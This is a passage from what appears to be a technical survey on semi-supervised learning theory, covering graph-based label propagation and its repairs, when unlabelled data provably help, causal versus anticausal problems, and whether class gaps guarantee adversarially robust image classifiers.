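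The formula gives predictions for inputs away from the data, which the assumptions do not. When the two moons lie in a plane in three-dimensional space, moving an input perpendicular to that plane multiplies every Gaussian weight by the same factor, so the prediction does not change if ε = 0, though real data are not this flat.

### Why more unlabelled data can make things worse

Adding unlabelled points can make label propagation worse, even though the graph then follows the data more closely. Nadler and colleagues proved this for the harmonic solution in two or more dimensions. If the number of labelled points stays fixed while the number of unlabelled points goes to infinity, the solution flattens to a constant almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each labelled point, where it matches the label.

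The reason is the price of a spike. Suppose f equals some constant everywhere except within a distance r of a labelled point, where it climbs steadily to the label. The slope inside the spike is proportional to 1/r, so the squared slope is proportional to 1/r². The volume of the spike is proportional to r^d in d dimensions. The penalty is therefore proportional to

(1/r²) × r^d = r^(d−2)

In one dimension this is 1/r, so narrow spikes have a large penalty and the function has to change gradually. In three dimensions it is r, which goes to zero as the spike narrows. A function that is constant except for narrow spikes at the labeled points can then fit every label with almost no penalty. In two dimensions, the penalty for this spike is the same at every width, but Nadler and colleagues constructed a logarithmic spike whose penalty also goes to zero.

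The five-point chain is misleading in one respect, because its points lie on a line. As points are added on a line, the method approaches a sensible limit, in which the slope between two labelled points is proportional to 1/p(x)², so the change is still concentrated in the gaps. A random walker on a line cannot go around a labelled point, but in two or more dimensions it can. As points are added there, a single labelled point becomes an ever smaller target and the walker takes longer and longer to hit one, while the time it takes to cross from one cluster to the other stays finite. Eventually the walker crosses between the clusters many times before it finds a label, and the label it finds no longer depends on where it started.

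In Nadler and colleagues' example, 3,000 points came from two bell-shaped clusters in the plane, with centres 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1. The clusters were the two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and each had two labelled points. Nearly all the values were very close to zero, and classifying by sign gave an error rate of 45%. A well-chosen threshold still gave sensible classes, so the tiny differences between the values were informative. When they computed the solution by repeated averaging and stopped after 1,000 steps, before it had converged, the error rate was 17.1%.

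Softer constraints, such as a squared penalty for missing the labels, don't prevent this, because the spiky function still fits the labels exactly. Holding σ fixed as the data grow doesn't prevent it either, and the method then fails even in one dimension.

Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Poisson Learning* that the solution approaches a constant, the average of the known labels weighted by the total edge weight dᵢ at each labelled point. Suppose each class has one labelled point, and the total edge weight is 12 at the point labelled 1 and 8 at the point labelled 0. Nearly every unlabelled point then gets a value of about 12/20, or 0.6, and the 0.5 threshold puts almost all of them in class 1. The predictions therefore depend on how crowded the surroundings of the two labelled points are. In 2003, Zhu and colleagues found digits piled up in one class, which looks like an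 early case of this.

Calder and colleagues tested the harmonic method, which this later literature calls Laplace learning, on MNIST with one label per class. Its accuracy was about 16%, where guessing would get 10%. When they subtracted the constant from every value before choosing the class, accuracy rose to 85.9%, so most of the failure at this number of labels came from a shift common to all points. The failure also disappears with more labels, and Laplace learning was about 95% accurate with 16 per class.

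### Repairs

One repair changes the exponent in the penalty. The p-Laplacian method minimises

Σ wᵢⱼ |f(i) − f(j)|^p

with p greater than 2, while still holding the labelled points fixed. The cost of a spike is then proportional to r^(d−p), so narrow spikes become expensive once p exceeds d. Livne (2026), in *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning*, reports proofs by others that the labels keep their influence in the infinite-data limit exactly when p > d. If the data lie on a manifold, d is its intrinsic dimension, which is about 13 for MNIST.

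In practice the best exponent is much smaller. On a graph of 10,000 MNIST digits with one label per class, Livne measured 35.7% accuracy at p = 2, 64.0% at p = 3 and 58.5% at p = 30. With five labels per class, p = 2 and p = 3 both gave about 84%. According to Livne, a graph of 10,000 points is far from the infinite limit, so a small increase in p is enough to avoid the collapse, and a larger one smooths too much.

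Raising p in the p-Laplacian preserves the labels' influence but weakens low-density separation, because a high exponent heavily penalizes any single large jump, including the jump between clusters that the cluster assumption requires. In the chain with the weak edge, the share of the change that falls in the gap drops from 77% at p = 2 to 51% at p = 3 and 27% at p = 30, close to the 25% it would be with no gap.

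Poisson learning, the method that Calder and colleagues propose, keeps p = 2 and changes how the labels enter. It gives up the requirement that f equal the label at each labelled point. Instead, each labelled point i becomes a source of strength yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ is the average label, and f solves

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j)) = yᵢ − ȳ at labelled points, and 0 at all others

with the weighted average Σ dᵢ f(i) set to zero. In the random-walk reading, walkers now start at the labelled points and carry their labels outwards, and each point tallies the labels of its visitors. After a long time, every point receives the same mix of visitors, and subtracting ȳ cancels that uninformative part. Only the early visits count. On the chain with the weak edge, the first three points get negative values and the last two positive ones, so Poisson learning puts the boundary in the gap as well.

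Calder and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They built the graphs from features that neural networks had learned without labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 100 random choices of the ten labelled images, one per class.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
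| Laplace learning | 16.1 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Nearest labelled point, by distance along the graph | 55.8 | 44.5 | 31.4 |
| p-Laplacian | 72.3 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Poisson learning | 90.2 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| PoissonMBO | 96.5 | 62.0 | 41.8 |

PoissonMBO starts from the Poisson solution and adjusts the boundary to reduce the total weight of the edges it cuts, using the true class sizes as additional information. The results behind all of these averages varied considerably with the choice of labelled images. For Poisson learning, the standard deviation was 4 percentage points on MNIST and 5.5 on CIFAR-10.

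The repairs fix the vanishing labels, but they can't improve the graph. Ten labels are nearly enough for MNIST, where neighbours almost always show the same digit. On CIFAR-10, ten labels leave more than half of the photographs misclassified, probably because too many edges in the graph join photographs of different classes. Even with 160 labels per class, Laplace learning reaches only 66.6% on CIFAR-10, though it works well on the other two collections with that many. Bengio and colleagues warned of a related limit in 2006. A method that relies on near neighbours needs enough points to trace the manifold, and if the manifold is strongly curved, that number can grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

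A different approach avoids the collapse by restricting f instead of penalising it. Belkin and Niyogi proposed computing the first few eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which are the patterns of values that vary least across edges, and fitting the labels with a combination of only those patterns. Such a combination cannot form spikes, and Nadler and colleagues note that it has a sensible limit as the data grow. Belkin and Niyogi justified the method by the manifold assumption, but Nadler and colleagues think it works because of low-density separation. If dense clusters are well separated, the first eigenvectors are nearly constant on each cluster, so a few labels are enough to fit them. On a manifold without clusters, the method succeeds only if the true labels happen to resemble a combination of a few smooth patterns.

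### Recent graph methods

*Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), which concerns learning from very few labels, still treats Poisson learning as the strongest of the classical methods. *Optimizing Classification of Infrequent Labels by Reducing Variability in Label Distribution* (2025) adds a term to Poisson learning that penalises overly uniform predictions, and reports better accuracy when labels are scarce. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) chooses scores that rank one class above another, whereas earlier methods choose scores that are similar within a class. The new method matches or beats other current graph methods and runs much faster.

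Livne's own contribution is a faster solver, which handles a graph of Amazon products with 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges in under nine minutes on a laptop. In a test on the three largest product classes, with five labels each, accuracy rose from 21.5% at p = 2 to 37.1% at p = 3. Guessing would get 33%, so the repair took the method from worse than chance to slightly better. The test was hard because it used only records of which products people bought together, with no information about the products themselves.

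Robertson, Holtz and colleagues (2025) combine the two repairs in *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances*. They minimise the p-Laplacian penalty, but instead of fixing the value at each labelled point, they require only that the average over the labelled points of one class exceed the average over those of the other classes by exactly 1. No single label has to be matched, so a few wrong ones do less damage. They report the best accuracy to date on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 when labels are few or partly wrong. For p = 2, they also prove that spreading the labels slightly over the graph beforehand lowers the worst-case error if more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. "Robust" in the title means robust to wrong labels. The inputs and the graph stay fixed, whereas an adversarial example changes the input and therefore its edges to other points.

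## When does knowing where the data lie help to predict labels?

With ten labels, label propagation classified most of MNIST correctly but misclassified more than half the photographs in CIFAR-10. To explain such differences, we need a theory that specifies how p(x) limits the possible labels. We can then use it to compare a supervised learner, which has n labelled examples, with a semi-supervised learner that also has m unlabelled ones. The usual measure is excess error, the learner's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. For supervised learners, it typically falls like 1/√n, or at best like 1/n. At the 1/√n rate, reducing excess error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels.

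### Clusters that only need naming

Castelli and Cover (1995) found a setting in which the excess error falls exponentially. The input distribution is a mixture with one component per class,

p(x) = a p(x|y = 1) + (1 − a) p(x|y = 0)

where a is the share of class 1. The mixture is identifiable if p(x) determines its two components. Two bell curves with different centres are identifiable. Evenly spread fish lengths are not, if the components may have any shape, because every possible cut gives two components that add up to the same p(x). In the identifiable case, unlabelled data reveal the components, and the labels only have to settle which component is which class. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Finite sample analysis of semi-supervised learning*, describe this last step as a simple hypothesis test.

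Suppose two species of fish overlap in length, so that 10% of each species falls on the wrong side of the best boundary. Each labelled fish counts as one vote for naming the side it falls on after its own species and the other side after the other species, and the majority decides. The names end up swapped with probability 10% after one label, 2.8% after three, 0.86% after five and 0.03% after eleven.

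A weakness of this approach is that it requires knowing the shape of the components in advance. *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) removes this requirement. Rigollet defines clusters as the connected pieces of the region where the density is at least some level λ, except that thin ribbons don't count as connections and pieces very close together count as one. The assumption is that the more probable label is the same throughout each cluster, though individual labels may differ. The method estimates the dense region from the unlabelled points, splits it into pieces, and labels each piece by a majority vote of the labelled points in it.

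If the clusters are known exactly, the excess error inside them is at most

2 Σⱼ δⱼ exp(−nδⱼ²/2)

If the label probabilities are constant within a cluster, δⱼ is the cluster's share of the data times the difference between its majority and minority label shares. For two equal clusters with 90% majorities, δⱼ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the bound is 2.9% with 50 labels and 0.05% with 100. Estimating the clusters slightly weakens the exponent and adds a term that shrinks as a power of m.

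Rigollet proved that unlabelled data cannot make the excess error fall at a faster rate outside the clusters, since the assumption does not constrain labels there. If even a small fixed share of inputs lies outside the clusters, the total excess error eventually falls no faster than a supervised learner's. Lowering λ brings more inputs into the clusters but makes the assumption stronger.

### Are the points dense enough to show the gap?

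A learner has to find real clusters from a finite sample, and a supervised learner can look for them too. Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data* (2008), asked when only the semi-supervised learner succeeds. In their model, the inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube and come from several components, whose sharp edges divide the data into regions. The quantity to predict varies smoothly within each region but may jump between regions. The margin γ is the width of the narrowest region, or gap between components, that a learner has to resolve. It is negative if components overlap.

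Whether knowing where the data lie helps depends on how γ compares with the typical distance between neighbouring points, which in d dimensions is about n^(−1/d) for n labelled points and m^(−1/d) for m unlabelled ones. The learner estimates the density from the unlabelled points and connects two inputs if a chain of short steps runs between them without a sudden change in density. It then predicts each input's label from the labelled points connected to it.

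The table gives the worst-case squared error in each regime for an example with 100 labelled points and ten billion unlabelled points in a unit square (d = 2). Labelled points are about 0.1 apart and unlabelled points about 0.00001 apart. The quantity to predict is smooth enough to have about two derivatives within each region. The errors omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between columns is meaningful.

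| Margin γ | With unlabelled data, at most | Any supervised learner, at least | Do unlabelled data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.3 | 0.046 | 0.046 | no |
| Gap of 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.1 | yes |
| Gap or overlap of 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| Overlap of 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.1 | yes |
| Overlap of 0.3 | 0.046 | 0.1 | yes |

With 100 labels, a supervised learner can locate the edge of a region only to within about 0.1. If the gap between regions is 0.3, this uncertainty does no harm, because no inputs fall in the strip where the edge might be. If the gap is 0.01, most of the strip contains data, and the learner averages labels from both sides. The unlabelled points are dense enough to reveal a gap of 0.01, but not one of 0.000001.

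More surprisingly, unlabelled points also help when components overlap. The densities of two components add up where they overlap, so the density jumps at the edge of the overlap, and unlabelled points can be used to locate the jump. This edge runs through data however large the overlap is, so the supervised learner always has a larger error because it doesn't know where the edge is. This case depends on the components having sharp edges, whereas for separated components, Singh and colleagues point to other estimators that can handle densities that fade gradually to zero.

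The gain can be much larger in classification. If one label is more probable than the others in each region, and the gap between regions is too narrow to detect from the labelled points, a semi-supervised learner needs only about log n labels to match a supervised learner with n labels. The number of unlabelled points it needs grows as a power of n.

The example uses ten billion points because the table requires m to be much larger than n^(2d), which is 100 million here. Higher dimensions require far more points, because halving the distance between points takes 2^d times as many. Singh and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for data on a manifold. If so, and if the intrinsic dimension of MNIST is about 13, its 60,000 training images lie roughly 0.43 of the full range apart, and 100 labelled images lie roughly 0.70 apart. The unlabelled images would then be useful only for gaps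 between those two widths. But Poisson learning, using learned features, did well on MNIST with only ten labels, so these worst-case conditions are probably much stricter than real data require.

Robustness requires a gap at least twice as wide as the perturbation budget. For any gap of fixed width, unlabelled data no longer improve the rate once there are enough labels (the first row of the table). But the number of labels needed can be very large. Resolving a gap of 0.1 in 13 dimensions would take about ten trillion.

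### What supervised learners get for free

The geometric form of the manifold assumption does not let semi-supervised learning reduce error at a faster rate than supervised learning. Lafferty and Wasserman (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression*, studied the prediction of a smooth function from data on a d-dimensional manifold inside a higher-dimensional space. They used ordinary local regression, which fits a simple function to the labelled points near each input. To choose the width of the neighbourhood, they fitted the function on half of the labelled data with a range of widths and kept the width that did best on the other half. For d of at least 4, the squared error with n labelled points then falls like n^(−4/(4+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even when the manifold is known.

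With ambient dimension D = 784, intrinsic dimension d = 13 and n = 10,000 labels, n^(−4/(4+D)) is 0.95, while n^(−4/(4+d)) is 0.11. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes a large difference, but the supervised learner benefits from it without seeing any unlabelled points.

Lafferty and Wasserman also proved that adding a graph Laplacian penalty to ordinary kernel regression doesn't change its convergence rate. They concluded that "the standard explanations" for the practical success of semi-supervised methods "are not correct". Stronger assumptions do improve the rate. If the function to predict has the same curvature as the density at every point, and the density is known, the error falls like n^(−8/(8+D)) instead of n^(−4/(4+D)). It's hard to see why a real problem would satisfy such a specific condition.

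Niyogi (2013) replied with problems in which knowing the manifold is decisive. In the version that Mey and Loog describe, the data lie on a closed curve in the plane, each half of the curve has a different label, and the curve can wind in any way. A learner that knows the curve only has to find the two points where the label changes. If the learner doesn't know the curve, no fixed number of labels guarantees a good result, because parts that are far apart along the curve can be arbitrarily close together in the plane.

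The two results are compatible because Lafferty and Wasserman keep the manifold fixed as the number of labels grows, whereas Niyogi allows it to become more tangled. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the gaps between clusters. Convergence rates describe what happens as labels accumulate, but semi-supervised learning is mostly used when labels are few. The graph Laplacian result is therefore compatible with the large gains on the two moons, where each class had one label.

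### If the labels can be anything

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, gave the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of p(x) but assumed no link between p(x) and the labels. In the simplest case, the data lie on a line, with positive labels to the left of some threshold and negative labels to the right. A supervised learner can put its threshold at the last positive example. A learner that knows p(x) can put it at the point that halves the probability between the last positive and the first negative example. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labels are enough for the supervised learner and 185 for the learner that knows p(x). As the required accuracy and confidence increase, the advantage approaches a factor of two, and no method that knows p(x) can achieve a larger advantage over this supervised learner.

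The proof stretches the line like rubber, which turns any continuous density into a uniform one and leaves every threshold a threshold. So if the threshold may be anywhere, clear clusters along the line help no more in predicting labels than evenly spread data.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for every set of candidate classifiers, knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels a learner needs by at most a constant factor. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, disproved this with an infinitely rich set of classifiers that only a semi-supervised learner can learn. They also proved a slightly weaker version of the conjecture for less rich sets when some candidate classifier is always right. Mey and Loog report that the constant in this version still depends on the set and can be arbitrarily large.

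Ben-David and colleagues also questioned how much Rigollet's assumption helps. They argued that a supervised learner needs at most about d times as many labels as a semi-supervised one, because it can search over all divisions of the space into k cells, each containing the points nearest to one of k centres. The argument holds only if such cells can separate the clusters. With two cells the boundary is a straight line, which cannot separate two interlocking moons.

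### When the assumption is false

Unlabelled data can make predictions worse, even when the distribution is ordinary. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, each class is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres are at 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, where the data are densest, and it misclassifies 16% of inputs. A learner that moves its boundary to 3 because the density there is half as high misclassifies 42%.

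Even when the density dips visibly between two clusters, the best boundary can lie elsewhere. If the clusters have centres at 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best boundary is at about 1.66, but the density between the centres is lowest at about 2.36. Moving the boundary to the dip raises the error from 8.5% to 10.7%, and in an extreme example with differently shaped classes the error doubles. A supervised learner that picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes would approach the best boundary as labels accumulate, while a learner that puts the boundary where density is lowest would stay in the dip however many unlabelled points it received.

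There is no general guarantee that using unlabelled data won't make predictions worse. Mey and Loog report a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled points for which a semi-supervised learner does worse on those points than its supervised counterpart. Checking the assumption requires labels, which the user lacks.

### Causes and effects

We can know some things about a problem without labels, such as whether the input causes the label or the reverse. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf and colleagues used the causal direction to predict where semi-supervised learning can work. They assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect.

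If the input is the dose of a poison and the label is whether the patient survives, we can't learn which dose kills from the doses people happen to take, so p(x) carries no information about p(y|x). If instead the input is a patient's temperature and the label is a disease that causes fever, p(x) is a mixture of the temperature distributions of healthy and sick people, as in Castelli and Cover's model, and its clusters may show where the boundary lies. Problems like the second, in which the learner predicts a cause from its effect, are called anticausal. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) reports that a later analysis of published benchmarks supported the prediction that unlabelled data help in anticausal problems but not in causal ones, such as the poison example.

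The rule has exceptions. If doctors who know the lethal dose choose the doses, the distribution of doses gives some information about the lethal dose. Mey and Loog also point out that p(x) determines which mistakes are common, so it can be useful even when it carries no information about p(y|x). The factor-of-two gain for thresholds is an example.

It isn't always obvious which type a problem belongs to. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of handwritten digits. If a writer draws digits that someone else specifies, the label causes the image. But if the writer chooses the digits and records the labels alongside, that choice causes both the image and the label.

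Schölkopf extended the idea to robustness. He hypothesized that adversarial examples should be impossible, or at least harder to find, when a classifier predicts an effect from its cause. A causal mechanism is a property of nature and should keep working when someone alters its input. If a classifier has learned exactly how the dose affects survival, any change to the dose that alters its prediction also alters whether the patient survives, so the changed input is not an adversarial example. In an anticausal problem, such as predicting a disease from a thermometer reading, someone can alter the reading without altering the disease. But a classifier trained on a causal problem only approximates the mechanism, and the approximation may be badly wrong away from the training data.

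The evidence for the hypothesis that causal problems are less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than anticausal ones is indirect. Schölkopf cites a defence that classifies images by modelling how each class produces them, which follows the causal direction. Comparing this defence with a standard classifier compares two ways of solving an anticausal problem. A direct test would compare causal and anticausal problems with similar inputs, perturbation budgets and accuracy. *CausalAdv* (2021) attributes adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations between labels and image style, and uses this explanation to improve training, but the explanation doesn't depend on causal problems being less vulnerable.

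If the hypothesis is right, anticausal problems would be the most exposed to adversarial examples, even though they are also the problems where clusters in p(x) are most likely to match the classes. That would complicate the link between the cluster assumption and robustness. Both can be true, because a robust classifier can exist even if training doesn't find it.

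## Does a gap between the classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists?

In r-separated data, any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four image collections, then proved that for any r-separated data, some classifier makes no mistakes and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. Several theorems from 2018 seem to prove the opposite, that every classifier must have adversarial examples, but they rely on different assumptions about how the data are spread.

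### The nearest-class classifier

The support of a class is the set of all inputs that the class can produce. Yang and colleagues' classifier picks the class whose support contains the point nearest to the input. To see why this classifier is robust, suppose an attacker moves an input x of class y by a distance of less than r, to x′.

- The original x belongs to class y, so x′ is less than r from class y.
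- Any point z of another class is at least 2r from x. By the triangle inequality, ‖x′ − z‖ ≥ ‖x − z‖ − ‖x′ − x‖ > 2r − r = r.

Class y is therefore nearer to x′ than any other class, and the classifier labels x′ correctly. With x′ = x, the same argument gives perfect clean accuracy. At a distance of exactly r, two classes can be equally near.

The proof works for any norm, any number of dimensions and classes of any shape. It also shows how smooth the classifier can be. If the score of each class is the distance from the input to that class, divided by r, a move of length r changes each score by at most 1. At x, the correct class has a score of 0 and the others have at least 2, so after the move the correct class's score is still no higher than any other. The Lipschitz constant of each score is 1/r, so a gap half as wide needs scores that can change twice as fast.

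### Gaps in image collections

Yang and colleagues measured L-infinity distances between images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes drawn from ImageNet). For each dataset, they found the smallest such distance between two training images, and the smallest between a test image and a training image. They also repeated the measurement between training images with randomly assigned labels.

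| Collection | Budget ε | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every gap is wider than 2ε, as the theorem requires. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images because one picture appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy. Two identical images with different labels reduce the gap to zero, so the theorem no longer applies. But the duplicates in Restricted ImageNet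 force a classifier to make only three errors among about 258,000 images.

The L-infinity gap is a weak requirement. A distance of 0.212 is 54 of the 255 steps in an image file, and two CIFAR-10 photographs are that far apart if one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 54 steps. This is probably why CIFAR-10 passes the test even with random labels, where the smallest gap is 0.125 and the theorem needs only 0.062. So a classifier can reproduce 50,000 random labels and be perfectly robust on the training images. The measured gap on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly shows that photographs differ from one another, and is little evidence of whether the classes form separate clusters. Yang and colleagues point out that the true labels give wider gaps than random ones, and on MNIST the difference is large. But on CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different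 label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones.

A gap between the classes in a finite sample also doesn't prove that the underlying distribution has one, since adding images can shrink the smallest gap but never widen it. If someone photographs the digit that turns from a 6 into a 9 at a hundred evenly spaced angles, the two classes in the sample have a gap between them, although the full range of angles has none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue from the test images that close pairs from different classes must be rare. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.22 of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of new images would be. However, this counts only distances to the 50,000 training images, and the class "cat" alone contains vastly more images than that. The survey *It Is All About Data* adds that researchers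 have no standard way to measure the separation between classes in a real dataset.

### Why adversarial examples can look unavoidable

The opposing theorems rely on isoperimetric inequalities, which limit how small the neighbourhood of a set can be. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The ε-expansion of a region is the region plus every point within ε of it. Among all regions that cover half the surface, a hemisphere has the smallest expansion.

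On a unit sphere in three dimensions, expanding a hemisphere by 0.1 raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same expansion leaves out at most one seven-millionth of the surface. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size, and nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the hemisphere's edge.

Now take any classifier and a class to which it assigns at most half the sphere. The rest of the sphere covers at least half, so its expansion covers almost everything. An input of the chosen class is safe only if it lies outside that expansion. In n dimensions, the share of safe inputs is at most

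V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where V is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The shape of the decision boundary makes no difference.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result. In the L2 norm, the share of safe inputs is at most

U × T(√(2π) × ε)

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube, and T(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. For a class that fills the cube evenly, U = 1. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5, T(1.25) is about 0.105, so any classifier that gives this class at most half the cube misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify, at least 89% of its inputs.

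But photographs are far from evenly spread through this cube, in which a random point looks like television static. Suppose that in photographs of some class, horizontally neighbouring colour values never differ by more than half their range. A CIFAR-10 image contains 1,536 non-overlapping pairs of neighbours, and two random values meet the condition with probability 3/4. The class then fills at most 0.75^1536 of the cube, or about 10^(−192), so U is at least about 10^192. Even at that value of U, the bound gives no guarantee for ε below about 11.8, which is more than twenty times the usual budget.

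Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a robust classifier may exist when U is large. They also show that having more pixels does not in itself make robustness harder to achieve. Turning every MNIST pixel into a 2 × 2 block quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles all L2 distances, including the size of the perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand. The enlarged MNIST has 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers are far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and how large a perturbation the attacker can make.

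Their definition of an adversarial example is also broader than the usual one, because it includes any nearby input that receives a different label, even if the change has altered the true class. If two classes together fill the cube, many inputs are close to the other class, and a correct classifier should change its answer when a small change moves an input into that class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes work that requires the prediction to stay the same from work that compares the prediction with the true label of the perturbed input.

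### When a small error rate puts errors everywhere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem where small perturbations never change the true class. One class is evenly spread over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The gap is 0.3, so Yang and colleagues' theorem applies with r = 0.15. The robust classifier only has to check whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre.

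Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network on 50 million points from the two spheres. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but when they searched for errors by moving along the inner sphere, the ones they found were on average only 0.18 from the random starting points. That is very close for this space, where the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. These perturbations stay on the data manifold, so adversarial examples do not have to leave it.

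The explanation is again isoperimetric. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate below two in a million. For networks of three different designs, the average distance to the nearest error was nearly as large as their error rates allowed.

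*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a general version for a broad family of spaces, including high-dimensional spheres, cubes and bell-shaped distributions. In such spaces, no classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1%, can be robust. Both theorems apply only to classifiers that make some errors. When the classes are separated, a classifier with no errors exists, and neither theorem limits its robustness.

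The link between error rate and distance to the nearest error also depends on the shape of the data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits, yet its average L2 distance from a digit is 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST does not force a model with a 1% error rate to have errors that close.

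A classifier that makes no errors on clean data isn't necessarily robust either. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which all the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane and belong to one class. Suppose the classifier's boundary runs at a height of 1 above the segment, except for 100 narrow dips to a height of 0.05, which together take up 1% of the segment. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1, but only straight up, succeeds for 1% of them. But every point is within 0.01 of a dip, so a slanted move of about 0.051 can take any input across the boundary. The classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, although a classifier that always predicts the one class would be perfectly robust.

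*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the data, typically by turning a list of random numbers from a bell curve into an image. For any division of these lists into two equally likely classes, at least 68% of each class lies within a distance of 1 of the other, however long the lists are. If moving a list by 1 changes the image by at most L, then at least 68% of images are within L of an image that the classifier puts in the other class.

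This argument applies even if the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, where U is infinite and the bound for the cube is useless. But a continuous function of this kind produces a single connected set of images, and a gap would split that set in two, so assuming such a function exists rules out r-separation. Whether this assumption describes real photographs better than r-separation does is an empirical question.

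*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the approach to convolutional networks with random weights.

### Data that occupy a small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal, in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reconcile the two sides by asking what data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1, with the data away from its edge. Suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, meaning that it errs on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker may move each by up to ε in the L2 norm. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its inputs in a set of volume at most

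C × exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The reason is that high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. The safe inputs of a class lie at least ε inside its region. Removing a layer of thickness ε from an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 leaves (1 − ε)^n of its volume, and no other region in the ball keeps a larger share. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that share is about 4 × 10^(−14). The safe inputs must fit in the remaining volume, so a classifier can be robust on most of a class only if most of the class occupies a tiny fraction of the ball's volume.

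A small volume is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on overlap. For each class k, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs must lie in a set Sₖ, and at most a fraction γ may lie within 2ε of any other class's set. They prove that a classifier with robust error at most δ + γ then exists. It assigns class k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except those also within ε of another class's set.

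If δ and γ are both zero, this is essentially Yang and colleagues' theorem with r = ε. Unlike that theorem, the new version tolerates exceptions. A few duplicate or mislabelled images reduce the gap to zero, but they increase δ or γ only by their small share of the data.

Pal and colleagues' main example is a distribution on the sphere for which Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative. They choose a point P on the sphere and place class 1 within a distance of 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. The density of class 1 rises so steeply towards P that inputs from that class are equally likely to be at any distance between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is evenly spread over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The bound is uninformative because the density of class 1 has no upper limit, which makes V infinite.

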